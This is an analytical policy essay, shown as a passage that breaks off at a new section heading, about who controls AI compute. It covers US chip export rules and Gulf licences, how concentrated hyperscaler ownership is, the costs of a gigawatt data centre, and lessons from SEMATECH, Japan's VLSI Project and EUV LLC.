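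BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. It removed most of the rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments. It therefore restored two central features of the Diffusion Rule on a smaller scale, sorting buyers by country and favouring American operators. Nobody enforced the original rule, so there is no record of what worldwide rationing would have done.

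### The case for selling

People who think the chip supplier holds the power disagree about how to use it. The Trump administration mostly wants to sell. In announcing its November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. The administration applies some of this logic even to China, where in 2026 it eased controls on certain chip sales and arranged to collect 25% of each sale. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* links these changes to a strategy of spreading American technology while earning money for the government.

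In a Middle East Institute memo on the Gulf licences, Mohammed Soliman calls the approach "compute diplomacy". He considers the number of chips modest, since a gigawatt of capacity takes about 500,000 of them, and thinks the licences matter for the precedent they set. He argues that a country that builds its AI on American chips under American security standards stays tied to American suppliers as it grows, and that an emerging market with a clear route to those chips has less reason to try Chinese ones. Soliman also thinks the United States can only stay ahead of China in total compute by building with partners abroad. He wants Washington to publish its security requirements and set delivery dates, because chips lose value during the wait for approval.

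Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, adds that exporters can attach their own rules to what they sell. A licence can require logging, inspections and the exclusion of Chinese equipment, and these practices may then become normal in the buyer's country. G42's conduct gives this some support. Around the time of its 2024 partnership with Microsoft, it removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold stakes in Chinese technology companies.

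Pax Silica applies the same thinking to a group of countries. The State Department launched this coalition in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea, which make equipment and memory, were among the first members, and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The coalition could ease Washington's problem that other states control many steps in that chain. Gulf states can use membership to become insiders before the next round of licences.

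### The case for holding back

In July 2026 the Trump administration moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, which freed it from most chip licensing. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) treats this as a serious mistake, because control over compute may become one of America's most valuable assets and the administration gave much of that control away for very little in return.

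They argue in part that requiring a licence for each large purchase gave Washington regular chances to bargain with the UAE. Commerce reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting conditions. Without licences, Washington loses those chances. They see no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, although Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. They also expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment.

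The limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres were conditions of the licences, so they lapsed when the licences did. Washington also has less authority to require protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Members of Congress had already repeated American intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China.

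Chavez is between the two camps. He supports the Gulf partnerships but worries that they could end up American in name only without effective oversight and lasting American leverage.

G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 only a first batch had arrived. Soliman regards slow approvals as waste, but someone who wants to hold back chips would probably see them as the time when a buyer is most willing to make concessions.

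### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could settle, at least in principle.

1. Can Chinese suppliers fill the orders that Washington refuses? The case for selling is much stronger if they can. For now Huawei produces so little compared with Nvidia that most refused buyers would simply go without. The answer could change if Chinese factories overcome their shortages.

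2. Do American chips tie the buyer to the United States? G42's break with Huawei suggests that they can, but it happened while G42 still needed American permission for its chips, so it may be better evidence for keeping the licences. Abu Dhabi's AI investor MGX has also put more money into a Paris data centre project with the French developer Mistral, which Just Security's authors read as an interest in keeping other options open.

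3. Does a sale use up the leverage? For the most part it doesn't, because the buyer will need new chips within a few years. Washington could also bring back the licence requirement for the UAE. But it couldn't take back the chips already there or the models trained on them, and if AI progresses quickly, a few years of access might be all a buyer needs.

4. Do chips abroad end up working for China? Some clearly do. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of several American cloud companies and had a lot of capacity in Malaysia. The administration's own November 2026 rule concedes the risk. What remains open is whether checks on data-centre customers can work without a licence for every large shipment.

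5. Do exports increase the compute available to the United States and its partners, or just move it around? Soliman's argument assumes an increase. If chip production is the bottleneck, as CNAS argues, a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that Texas doesn't get. Patel argued in January 2025 that Western countries were short of data centres, in which case some of the chips would have had nowhere else to go. The answer therefore depends on whether American builders run out of chips or of powered buildings first, and that can change from one year to the next.

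## The view that control goes to a few companies

The US government can refuse a chip to a buyer in Riyadh, but when chips are short, the seller usually decides which of the permitted buyers gets them first. Some critics of sovereign compute therefore think that control goes to companies, whichever state spends the money. Open Future criticises the European gigafactories partly on these grounds.

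A government that wants frontier compute has to buy from one of very few chip designers, usually Nvidia. It then needs someone to run the machines and customers to use them. The hyperscalers and the AI developers that rent from them have the most experience and the most demand. So once the government has paid, companies decide who gets the capacity.

A government can't easily avoid the queue by ordering its own chips, because Nvidia has already reserved much of what goes into them. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is roughly ten times the planned investment in all of Europe's gigafactories.

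### How much the largest companies own

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Meta had about 10%, twice as much as all Chinese companies combined, excluding smuggled chips.

There is no public register of chip owners, so Epoch works out how many chips were sold from the revenue that sellers report. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, which is why the five companies' share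 of compute is so much larger than their share of Nvidia's sales.

Epoch's method has several gaps. A sizeable minority of chips belongs to an "Other" group that Epoch cannot break down. Sellers may book revenue months before a chip is running. Epoch also assigns ownership informally, so it may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own. Google's lead depends on the unit of measurement. Almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents come from its own TPU chips. Epoch converts these using their peak speed on paper, but real performance varies with the task.

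An earlier Epoch estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The difference between the two estimates probably comes from a correction Epoch made in April 2026, when it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. It cut the world total by about 5%, which is enough to raise 67% to 70% and 60% to 63%. Both estimates show a rise of seven or eight points since early 2024.

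Sales since then are mixed evidence for this view. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, its "hyperscale" customers accounted for $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion in data centre revenue, or 56%. Growth rates in the same filing imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier. Nvidia's category is probably broader than Epoch's five companies, so the change in share is more useful than the share itself. Sales to everyone else, including specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, nearly tripled. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but Google no longer keeps all of them, so ownership may be spreading a little beyond the five.

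### Who uses the chips

Owning compute and using it are different things, and some of the heaviest users own almost none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
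|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed into chips, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a larger error in that figure.

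The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million were running at the time, so these developers used 38% to 51% of the total. The rest did other work, such as choosing advertisements and posts for social media users or running smaller companies' models.

Owners decide how to divide their chips among these uses. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google DeepMind. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

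The Colossus deal supports the claim that companies allocate compute, but it also shows that the few companies doing so compete with each other, so a tenant that can't get chips from one can try another. Large tenants also have some power. Anthropic, for example, is by far the biggest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon would struggle to replace it quickly.

The companies that rent compute may soon matter more than those that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, because the chip industry may not be able to keep up. In that scenario, two companies that own few chips would decide how most of the world's AI compute is used.

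### What a long contract gives a developer

A developer with a short rental can lose access to its machines at the next renewal, while a long contract gives it a claim on particular capacity for years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such long contract in detail.

Anthropic has agreed to lease more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. A company set up for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees most of the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Anthropic rents the buildings from Fluidstack, which leases five sites from their developers. Google supports Fluidstack's rent and can take over the lease at one site if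 Fluidstack defaults.

As long as Anthropic pays, it decides what the chips compute for most of their useful life, without needing to own them. If Anthropic fails, its suppliers have the first chance to step in.

Even in this sense, developers don't control some of the compute that runs their models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on its own machines, which are separate from OpenAI's fleet and have perhaps a quarter as much compute. OpenAI probably can't move those machines to research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them.

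A state that wants influence over AI companies in return for funding them also has to compete with lenders who don't ask for it. The companies do need money. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic's lenders committed $24 billion at 5.75% interest with Broadcom's guarantee, and another $4.5 billion at 8.5% without it. In return they got interest and a claim on the racks, but no say over what Anthropic trains.

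### Where the money for a 1-gigawatt data centre goes

Suppose a government outside the United States, with no AI chip industry of its own, pays for a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre of this size costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment and buildings, the total in Epoch's cost model is $8.5 billion a year.

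These figures are enough to work out a rough split. Let S be the up-front cost of servers and networking, and F the cost of everything else. Epoch converts each into a yearly cost with a factor that reflects how long the asset lasts and what capital costs. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Ignoring small items such as land,

S + F = 38

0.24S + 0.13F = 8.5 − 0.9 = 7.6

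S is about $24 billion and F is about $14 billion, give or take $2 billion because the factors are rounded. Servers alone make up 60% of the yearly cost, which implies they cost about $21 billion and networking about $3 billion.

The chips are most of the server cost. Epoch assumes in its model that the servers are Nvidia's GB200 systems, and a gigawatt can power about 480,000 of their chips. Google reportedly ordered 400,000 of them in 2024 for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each. At that price, the government's chips would cost about $18 billion.

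For the other $14 billion, the investment firm Bernstein has a breakdown, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators, transformers, backup power and cooling take about 19% of the total between them. Applying that percentage to Epoch's total gives:

| Part | Up-front cost | Does the money go abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $18 billion | Yes |
| Rest of the servers | $3 billion | Nearly all |
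| Networking | $3 billion | Nearly all |
| Power and cooling equipment | $7 billion | Often |
| Buildings, grid connection and other works | $7 billion | Mostly not |

So foreign suppliers get at least $24 billion of the $38 billion, or nearly two-thirds. If the country also imports its power and cooling equipment, they get about four-fifths.

Bernstein's own total is a little lower, at about $35 billion, and some other estimates are higher, but the split is similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion, of which $30 billion was computing hardware. The chairman of Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total.

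Nvidia would keep a third of the government's entire outlay after production costs. Its gross margin is about 75%, which comes to around $13 billion of the $18 billion. Bernstein estimates that the foundry that makes the chips gets only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt.

The supplier's share also grows over time because the government has to replace the servers long before the buildings. Servers and networking are 68% of the yearly cost in Epoch's model. If they last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and their share to nearly 80%.

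Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. Epoch's assumptions imply a bill of about $0.6 billion a year at American prices. Even if a government paid the record-low Saudi solar price of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for all its power, day and night, it would save only about 6% of the yearly cost. The Gulf's main advantage in energy is that it can supply a gigawatt quickly, while builders elsewhere have to wait.

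A government that owns its chips and has the staff to run them can decide who uses them, even if it bought them from a foreign supplier. Companies gain influence when the government hires one of them to operate the site, when it needs a large tenant to cover the costs, and whenever it wants new chips.

### Governments can still overrule the companies

Companies that sell or run AI compute need export licences, pay taxes and must obey the law wherever they operate. Nvidia's business in China is the clearest example of a government overruling one of them.

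Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits. In 2025 the US government tightened the limits, and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. That November, GamesBeat reported that sales of high-end chips remained blocked, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built good relations with President Trump and warned that the United States risked falling behind in AI. The same month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China.

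The government later allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% cut. A year after Kress's remarks, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data centre chips in China when it forecast the next quarter. Export limits may not be the only reason, since Kress had also blamed growing competition there. The pause in H20 exports is better evidence, because it followed directly from a change in American rules.

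The US government used its power to decide which countries Nvidia could sell to, but Nvidia still chose among the remaining buyers. It had plenty to choose from, and its revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was double that of a year earlier.

The government that prevailed was also Nvidia's own. France or the UAE can tax a data centre on its territory, inspect it and give orders to the company that runs it, but neither could have stopped Nvidia from selling to China, or made it ship chips to Paris or Abu Dhabi first. So the reply gives most paying states only limited reassurance. Nvidia has also got its way in Washington, on the AI Diffusion Rule, although it is unclear how much its opposition mattered.

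## What the research consortia of Japan and the United States achieved

Japan and the United States began funding chip research decades ago, so it is now clear which firms and countries ended up with the technology. Europe's gigafactories and the Gulf's data centres are still too new to show who gains control when a state pays. The best-known research programmes are Japan's VLSI Project of 1976 and the American consortium SEMATECH of 1987. A smaller American consortium, EUV LLC, matters at least as much for AI, because it paid for early work on the machines that print today's advanced chips.

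### Japan's VLSI Project

In the mid-1970s Japan's trade ministry, MITI, feared that the country's computer makers would not survive foreign competition, above all from IBM. To match IBM's next machines, they would need very large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more transistors onto each chip. In 1976 MITI set up a four-year research consortium of five firms: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that MITI put in 30 billion yen and the companies an equal amount. The total was very roughly $250 million at the exchange rates of the time.

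Researchers from the five firms worked in joint laboratories on NEC's premises, with a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage from hosting them. They worked on manufacturing problems that all five firms shared, mainly how to print finer patterns and improve silicon crystals, while the companies designed their products themselves. Nikon and Canon, which made lithography equipment, sold machines and services to the project but had no share in its results.

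Japan then overtook the United States in the chip market. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) report in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* that American manufacturers had held more than two-thirds of the world market until the mid-1970s. At one point in the 1980s, Japanese firms met about 90% of world demand for the 256K DRAM, a standard memory chip of that decade. By 1989, Intel had stopped making DRAM, and Japan had 53% of the whole chip market, compared with 37% for the United States.

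Japan's toolmakers also gained market share. An American firm, GCA, had about 90% of the market for steppers, the lithography machines that expose a wafer one small area at a time. Nikon released its own stepper in 1980, Canon followed in 1983, and the two came to dominate the market.

It is less clear how much of this the project caused. The state telephone company, NTT, ran its own chip projects at the same time, and Ham, Linden and Appleyard note in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (1998) that observers credited both programmes with Japan's catching up. The five firms were also large conglomerates that paid for chip factories with profits from other businesses until the early 1990s.

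The project's main technical bet was wrong. MITI and the companies expected chipmakers to need electron beams to draw fine patterns in the 1980s, but ordinary optical lithography kept improving. Sigurdson cites one estimate that between a quarter and a third of the money went to the United States to buy the best equipment available. That equals at least half of MITI's contribution.

Some company insiders said that only the equipment makers benefited. According to them, the researchers in the joint laboratories had little support from their companies' business departments, and the firms took part mainly because the money was free. Sigurdson reports these doubts but still thinks the project gave the industry a tremendous boost.

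The boost was probably real, since in its early years the project added research money worth 3 or 4% of Japanese firms' chip sales. But better tools can't have been the whole explanation, because differences in how companies ran their factories also affected output. In a talk printed in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that Japanese plants produced wafers two to three times as fast as American plants with the same equipment. About 98% of the Japanese plants' wafers also made it through the production line intact, against 80 to 90% in the United States.

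Japan's lead lasted from about 1984 to 1990, by Sigurdson's reckoning. American firms moved into microprocessors just as demand for personal computers took off, and big buyers of memory turned to suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan. Japan's recession then made it harder for the conglomerates to keep investing. By 1997 Japan's share of the chip market was down to 36%. NEC and Hitachi later merged their memory businesses to form Elpida.

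The Japanese state and five companies paid for the research, and those companies gained the market for a while. The firms that could now withhold the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips are South Korean and American.

### Japan's later consortia

When the industry slumped in the 1990s, Japan tried to repeat the VLSI Project. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, lists twelve new programmes. Not all of them were state-funded. Selete, for example, was a joint company that ten chipmakers funded themselves, although it had close ties to publicly funded projects.

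The first phase of a consortium called ASET was meant to be the new VLSI Project. Its researchers produced 1,288 technical disclosures and 101 registered patents. Fujimura considers their results satisfactory, but the industry took little interest in them. Most of the results concerned manufacturing equipment, and the equipment makers had no direct part in promoting the research.

Other programmes duplicated each other's work. MIRAI was supposed to find new insulating materials for transistors, and Selete was supposed to build transistors with them. They were in the same building, yet the researchers learned of each other's progress only at open seminars and conferences. The best material depends on the transistor's design, and vice versa, so the two groups ended up doing nearly the same research. A Selete engineer told Fujimura that the leading companies were ahead of the consortium and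 would use its processes only if their own failed. Ten materials and equipment firms then formed another consortium, CASMAT, and none of them joined MIRAI.

Fujimura has a plausible explanation for why Japan's earlier approach to consortia stopped working. In the 1970s, the lithography machine largely determined how small a pattern a factory could print, so a consortium could concentrate on that machine and ignore the rest of the process. By the late 1990s, the steps in chipmaking affected one another much more. To make copper wiring, for instance, a chipmaker cuts trenches into an insulating layer, fills them with copper and grinds off the excess. The grinder has to remove the copper and the much more fragile insulator at the same speed, or the next layer won't lie flat. The toolmaker, the materials supplier and the chipmaker therefore have to solve the problem together, but Japan's consortia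 mostly kept them apart.

These consortia are weak evidence against state funding in general, because better-organised ones might have achieved more. But they suggest that the VLSI Project had not found a reliable method. Japan has since given large subsidies to individual manufacturers, including the new company Rapidus.

### SEMATECH and the turn to toolmakers

Japan's rise alarmed American chipmakers and the Pentagon. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the chipmakers' decline might threaten national security. That year the industry formed SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), which had 14 member firms by 1988. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of its budget of about $200 million a year. NEC, which had a factory in the United States, asked to join in 1988, but SEMATECH refused because it admitted only American companies.

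Under the plan for Sematech, public money would buy the United States a head start rather than lasting control of the results. Webre (1987) analysed the proposal for the Congressional Budget Office in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, while Congress was still deciding. Members would get new manufacturing techniques first, and other firms could license them after a delay. Toolmakers would also build the techniques into their machines, so the knowledge would eventually reach chipmakers everywhere. Webre still saw a case for funding, because manufacturing improvements are easy to copy and companies therefore spend too little on them. The planned budget would have raised American research on commercial chip manufacturing by about a third.

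SEMATECH started badly. It planned to run two production lines, one using memory technology from IBM and the other from AT&T, so that members could learn from them together. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive next-generation technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Members also found that they could learn little about manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. For a time, the consortium had no full-time leader.

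The deeper problem was that the members were competitors. Much of a chipmaker's advantage came from its manufacturing process, and Ham and colleagues explain that the firms did not want to reveal theirs. In its second year, SEMATECH therefore turned to a problem all its members shared, the poor quality of American machines and materials. It funded joint projects with suppliers, tested their tools and taught them quality control. The suppliers also worried about leaks, so most projects moved to the suppliers' own sites, and the suppliers generally kept the patents and other rights.

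Federal support ended in 1996 after a total of about $850 million. By then the market had turned. Schacht and McLoughlin give these shares of world sales:

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1987 | 37% | 47% |
| Chips, 1997 | 46% | 36% |
| Chipmaking equipment, 1997 | 50% | 41% |

American toolmakers had lost their lead to Japan as recently as 1990, so the last row is a recovery too.

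Moore thought SEMATECH had played a part, as had many other things. Independently of SEMATECH, the United States and Japan had agreed to open Japan's market to American chips, the boom in personal computers favoured Intel's microprocessors, and Korean firms took memory sales from Japan.

Europe ran a similar programme, JESSI, from 1989 to 1996. Its budget was about $2.4 billion after cuts, half of it public, so European governments spent more on it than Washington spent on SEMATECH. According to Sigurdson, Europe's share of the chip market nevertheless fell in the first half of the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because JESSI had a much wider range of projects and Philips, a leading member, had to leave most of them during a financial crisis. But JESSI's record is a reason to doubt that a well-funded consortium is enough to reverse an industry's decline.

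### What happened to members' research spending

Economists have tried to isolate SEMATECH's effect by comparing its members with other firms. The best-known attempt, *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), tested two explanations of why firms had joined. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promise to spend more on research that also benefits their rivals, which no firm would do alone. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating each other's work, so each can spend less. Irwin and Klenow argued that only commitment would justify a subsidy, because firms already have a strong incentive to share costs.

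They used accounts from 71 American firms for the years 1971 to 1993. Leaving aside their adjustment for a firm's age, the equation is

y(i,t) = c(i) + d(t) + r·y(i,t−1) + s·M(i,t)

where y(i,t) is firm i's research spending in year t as a percentage of its sales. The term c(i) captures lasting differences between firms, and d(t) captures whatever affected the whole industry that year. The term with r allows for the fact that firms change their budgets gradually. M(i,t) is 1 if the firm belonged to SEMATECH that year and 0 otherwise, so s is the immediate effect of membership. If a firm stays a member, the effect builds up to s/(1−r).

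Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH membership reduced a firm's annual research spending by 1.04% of its sales, or 1.53% when larger firms were given more weight. For a member with $1 billion in sales, that is $10 million to $15 million a year. They took this as evidence that members were sharing research, and so as a reason to doubt that SEMATECH needed public money.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) repeated the calculations with some of the original data. They found that the −1.04 was a mistake and should have been about −0.01, which is effectively zero, but they confirmed the −1.53. Only six of the 71 firms in the sample had ever been SEMATECH members, and 12 made no semiconductors.

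When they kept only the large, broad-based chipmakers, the estimate was similar to the original but too uncertain to rule out zero. With smaller chipmakers and chip designers added, s was −1.21 and r was 0.36, so the long-run effect was −1.21/(1−0.36), or a reduction of about 1.9% of sales. They then extended the data to 1998 and added 46 firms, which should have made the estimate more precise, but the results varied widely. Most versions still gave a reduction, in one case of almost 9% of sales, but another gave an increase.

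Part of the problem is that few comparable firms were outside SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang cite a claim that its members accounted for at least three-quarters of American chip sales. SEMATECH's work also changed from year to year, while the basic equation assumes a constant effect.

Flamm and Wang's more important objection is to what Irwin and Klenow inferred from their result. Suppose 14 firms each spend $1 million testing the same machine. If they test it together, total spending falls by $13 million and every firm still gets the test results. The drop is then a saving that the firms may be able to use well. In Flamm and Wang's example, two firms must each complete the same three preliminary projects before developing a product of their own. Neither product is worth the full cost, but both become worthwhile if the firms split the preliminary work, so sharing alone would lead to more research.

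They also point out that a subsidy can make sense even when sharing is the only motive, because inventors rarely collect the full value of their inventions to society. So even if members' spending did fall, the government's money may still have been well spent.

Flamm and Wang think the strongest evidence for SEMATECH is that most members kept paying after the subsidy ended. That is good evidence that the members found it useful, but a weaker argument for the subsidy, since the firms might have paid all along. Clark McFadden, who introduced the session at which Moore spoke, doubted that they would have formed the consortium without the government. Moore's argument was that Intel alone by then paid more tax every quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH. This supports the subsidy only if SEMATECH was responsible for a good part of Intel's profits, which nobody has established.

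SEMATECH did not stay under national control for long either. It began working with foreign firms in the mid-1990s and became International SEMATECH in 1999, with five foreign companies, including TSMC, among its 13 members.

SEMATECH's more lasting legacy may be its suppliers, the American toolmakers. Washington can apply its export law to chips made in Taiwan or South Korea largely because the factories there use American machines. If SEMATECH helped the toolmakers through a bad decade, it helped preserve that power, though hardly anyone seems to have had this in mind in 1987. The evidence that it helped them is thin. Flamm and Wang generally found a small increase in the research spending of cooperating suppliers, but they couldn't distinguish it from zero. In lithography, the step where Japan had done the most damage, American firms did not recover. In the late 1990s Nikon had 50% of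 the stepper market, Canon 29% and the Dutch company ASML 10%. All the American makers together had less than 10%.

### EUV LLC and the Dutch monopoly

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories, AT&T's Bell Laboratories and Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese engineer at NTT, were among the pioneers of extreme ultraviolet lithography. Kinoshita presented the first results in 1986 to an audience that didn't seem to believe him. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, describes how the Energy Department paid for a national research programme from 1994 and then dropped it during budget cuts.

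To keep the researchers together, Intel formed EUV LLC in 1997 with two other American chipmakers, Motorola and AMD. The consortium committed $250 million to three national laboratories. The companies paid the whole cost of the new research, and in return they got access to more than 100 government researchers and the rights to those researchers' inventions. The Energy Department kept the right to use the inventions for defence without paying. Semiconductor Digest reported that the energy secretary, Federico Peña, admitted taxpayers would get no direct return on the millions they had already spent.

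Chipmakers don't build lithography machines, so EUV LLC needed a company that did. Nikon was the obvious candidate, and in January 1998 the consortium was negotiating a licence with it. Critics objected that a Japanese firm would get technology from American public laboratories and might use it to drive its remaining American competitors out of business. Supporters answered that the consortium was paying for the research and should be free to choose the best manufacturer.

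The government could intervene because it owned the laboratories. Its agreement with EUV LLC included a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which required participants to use the results to support American manufacturing. The government ultimately did not let the consortium license Japanese toolmakers.

ASML was more acceptable. Both American and Japanese firms regarded the Netherlands as neutral ground, and Intel wanted ASML to join because it would speed up the work. Some American officials objected to this too, so ASML had to promise to build a factory in the United States as large as its Dutch one, buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what its own European research consortium had learned. It signed in June 1999, as Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported.

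The US government had one more chance to keep an American-owned lithography company in 2000, when ASML made an offer for SVG Lithography, a rival that had long supplied Intel. By VerWey's account, SVG was the last American supplier of lithography tools. After a lengthy national security review, the government approved the purchase in 2001 on condition that ASML sell SVG's optics business, Tinsley.

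EUV LLC closed in 2004 after building a working prototype, but the technology was still far from commercial use. In 2005 one conference speaker predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was running short of money, and in 2012 its biggest customers rescued the project by buying shares and funding research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. The $6 billion total was 24 times what EUV LLC had committed to the laboratories. The first products with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019.

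Japan's government and the European Commission paid for EUV research directly, whereas the American consortium ran on company money. The American programme was the best funded of the three. Europe spent the least on this stage of the research but ended up with the manufacturer, ASML, which now has about 90% of the world lithography market and all of the market for EUV machines. Nikon and Canon, which once had nearly 80% of the stepper market between them, now have about 10% of the lithography market.

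The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that shutting out the Japanese firms had prevented healthy competition in EUV. He may be right, but Nikon also spent years on a rival technique that used electron beams and abandoned it only in 2005. Japanese researchers were exchanging results with EUV LLC from 2001, and Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to draw the company further into EUV. Nikon might well have dropped out anyway.

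The American government could keep a Japanese company from getting the technology, but it had less influence over where the technology ended up because it had no strong American company to put in ASML's place.

### Who can stop an EUV machine

The Dutch government has the most direct control today, because ASML's machines leave from its territory. It does not allow sales of EUV machines to China. ASML also has power over its customers after they buy a machine, because the machines need constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has about 10,000 support engineers stationed in its customers' factories. A factory that lost this support would soon be in difficulty, even with its machines already installed.

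Washington has influence over ASML's EUV machines because many of their important parts are American. ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of each machine. The light source depends on Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought for $2.5 billion after an offer in 2012. Chipmakers also need American machines to coat, etch and inspect the wafers that an EUV scanner prints. This dependence gives the United States legal and practical grounds to intervene, although it still relies on Dutch cooperation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and the department has not published any evidence.

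Japan lost the lead in lithography scanners but still supplies much of the equipment and materials used with them. Gilli and colleagues put Tokyo Electron's share of the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating for EUV at essentially 100%. Japanese firms also make most of the coating itself and nearly all the blank plates that carry the circuit pattern. Lasertec, another Japanese firm, has a near-monopoly on a key tool for inspecting the finished plates. An EUV machine can't produce a leading-edge chip without these tools and materials. The VLSI Project's core members did not include materials and equipment suppliers, so there is little reason to think MITI's 30 billion yen gave Japan this position.

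The United States plans to fund lithography again. insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary, non-binding agreement to invest $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV. xLight wants to be working on wafers by 2028. It hopes to fit its light source into the machines of the Dutch company ASML, so if it succeeds, the United States will supply another important part of those machines.

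## What became of chip makers founded or rescued by states

SEMATECH and the VLSI Project paid for research and left the factories to private companies. Other governments founded chipmakers, bought them or kept them from failing. These governments held shares, loans and sometimes board seats, which ought to give them more control than a research grant would.

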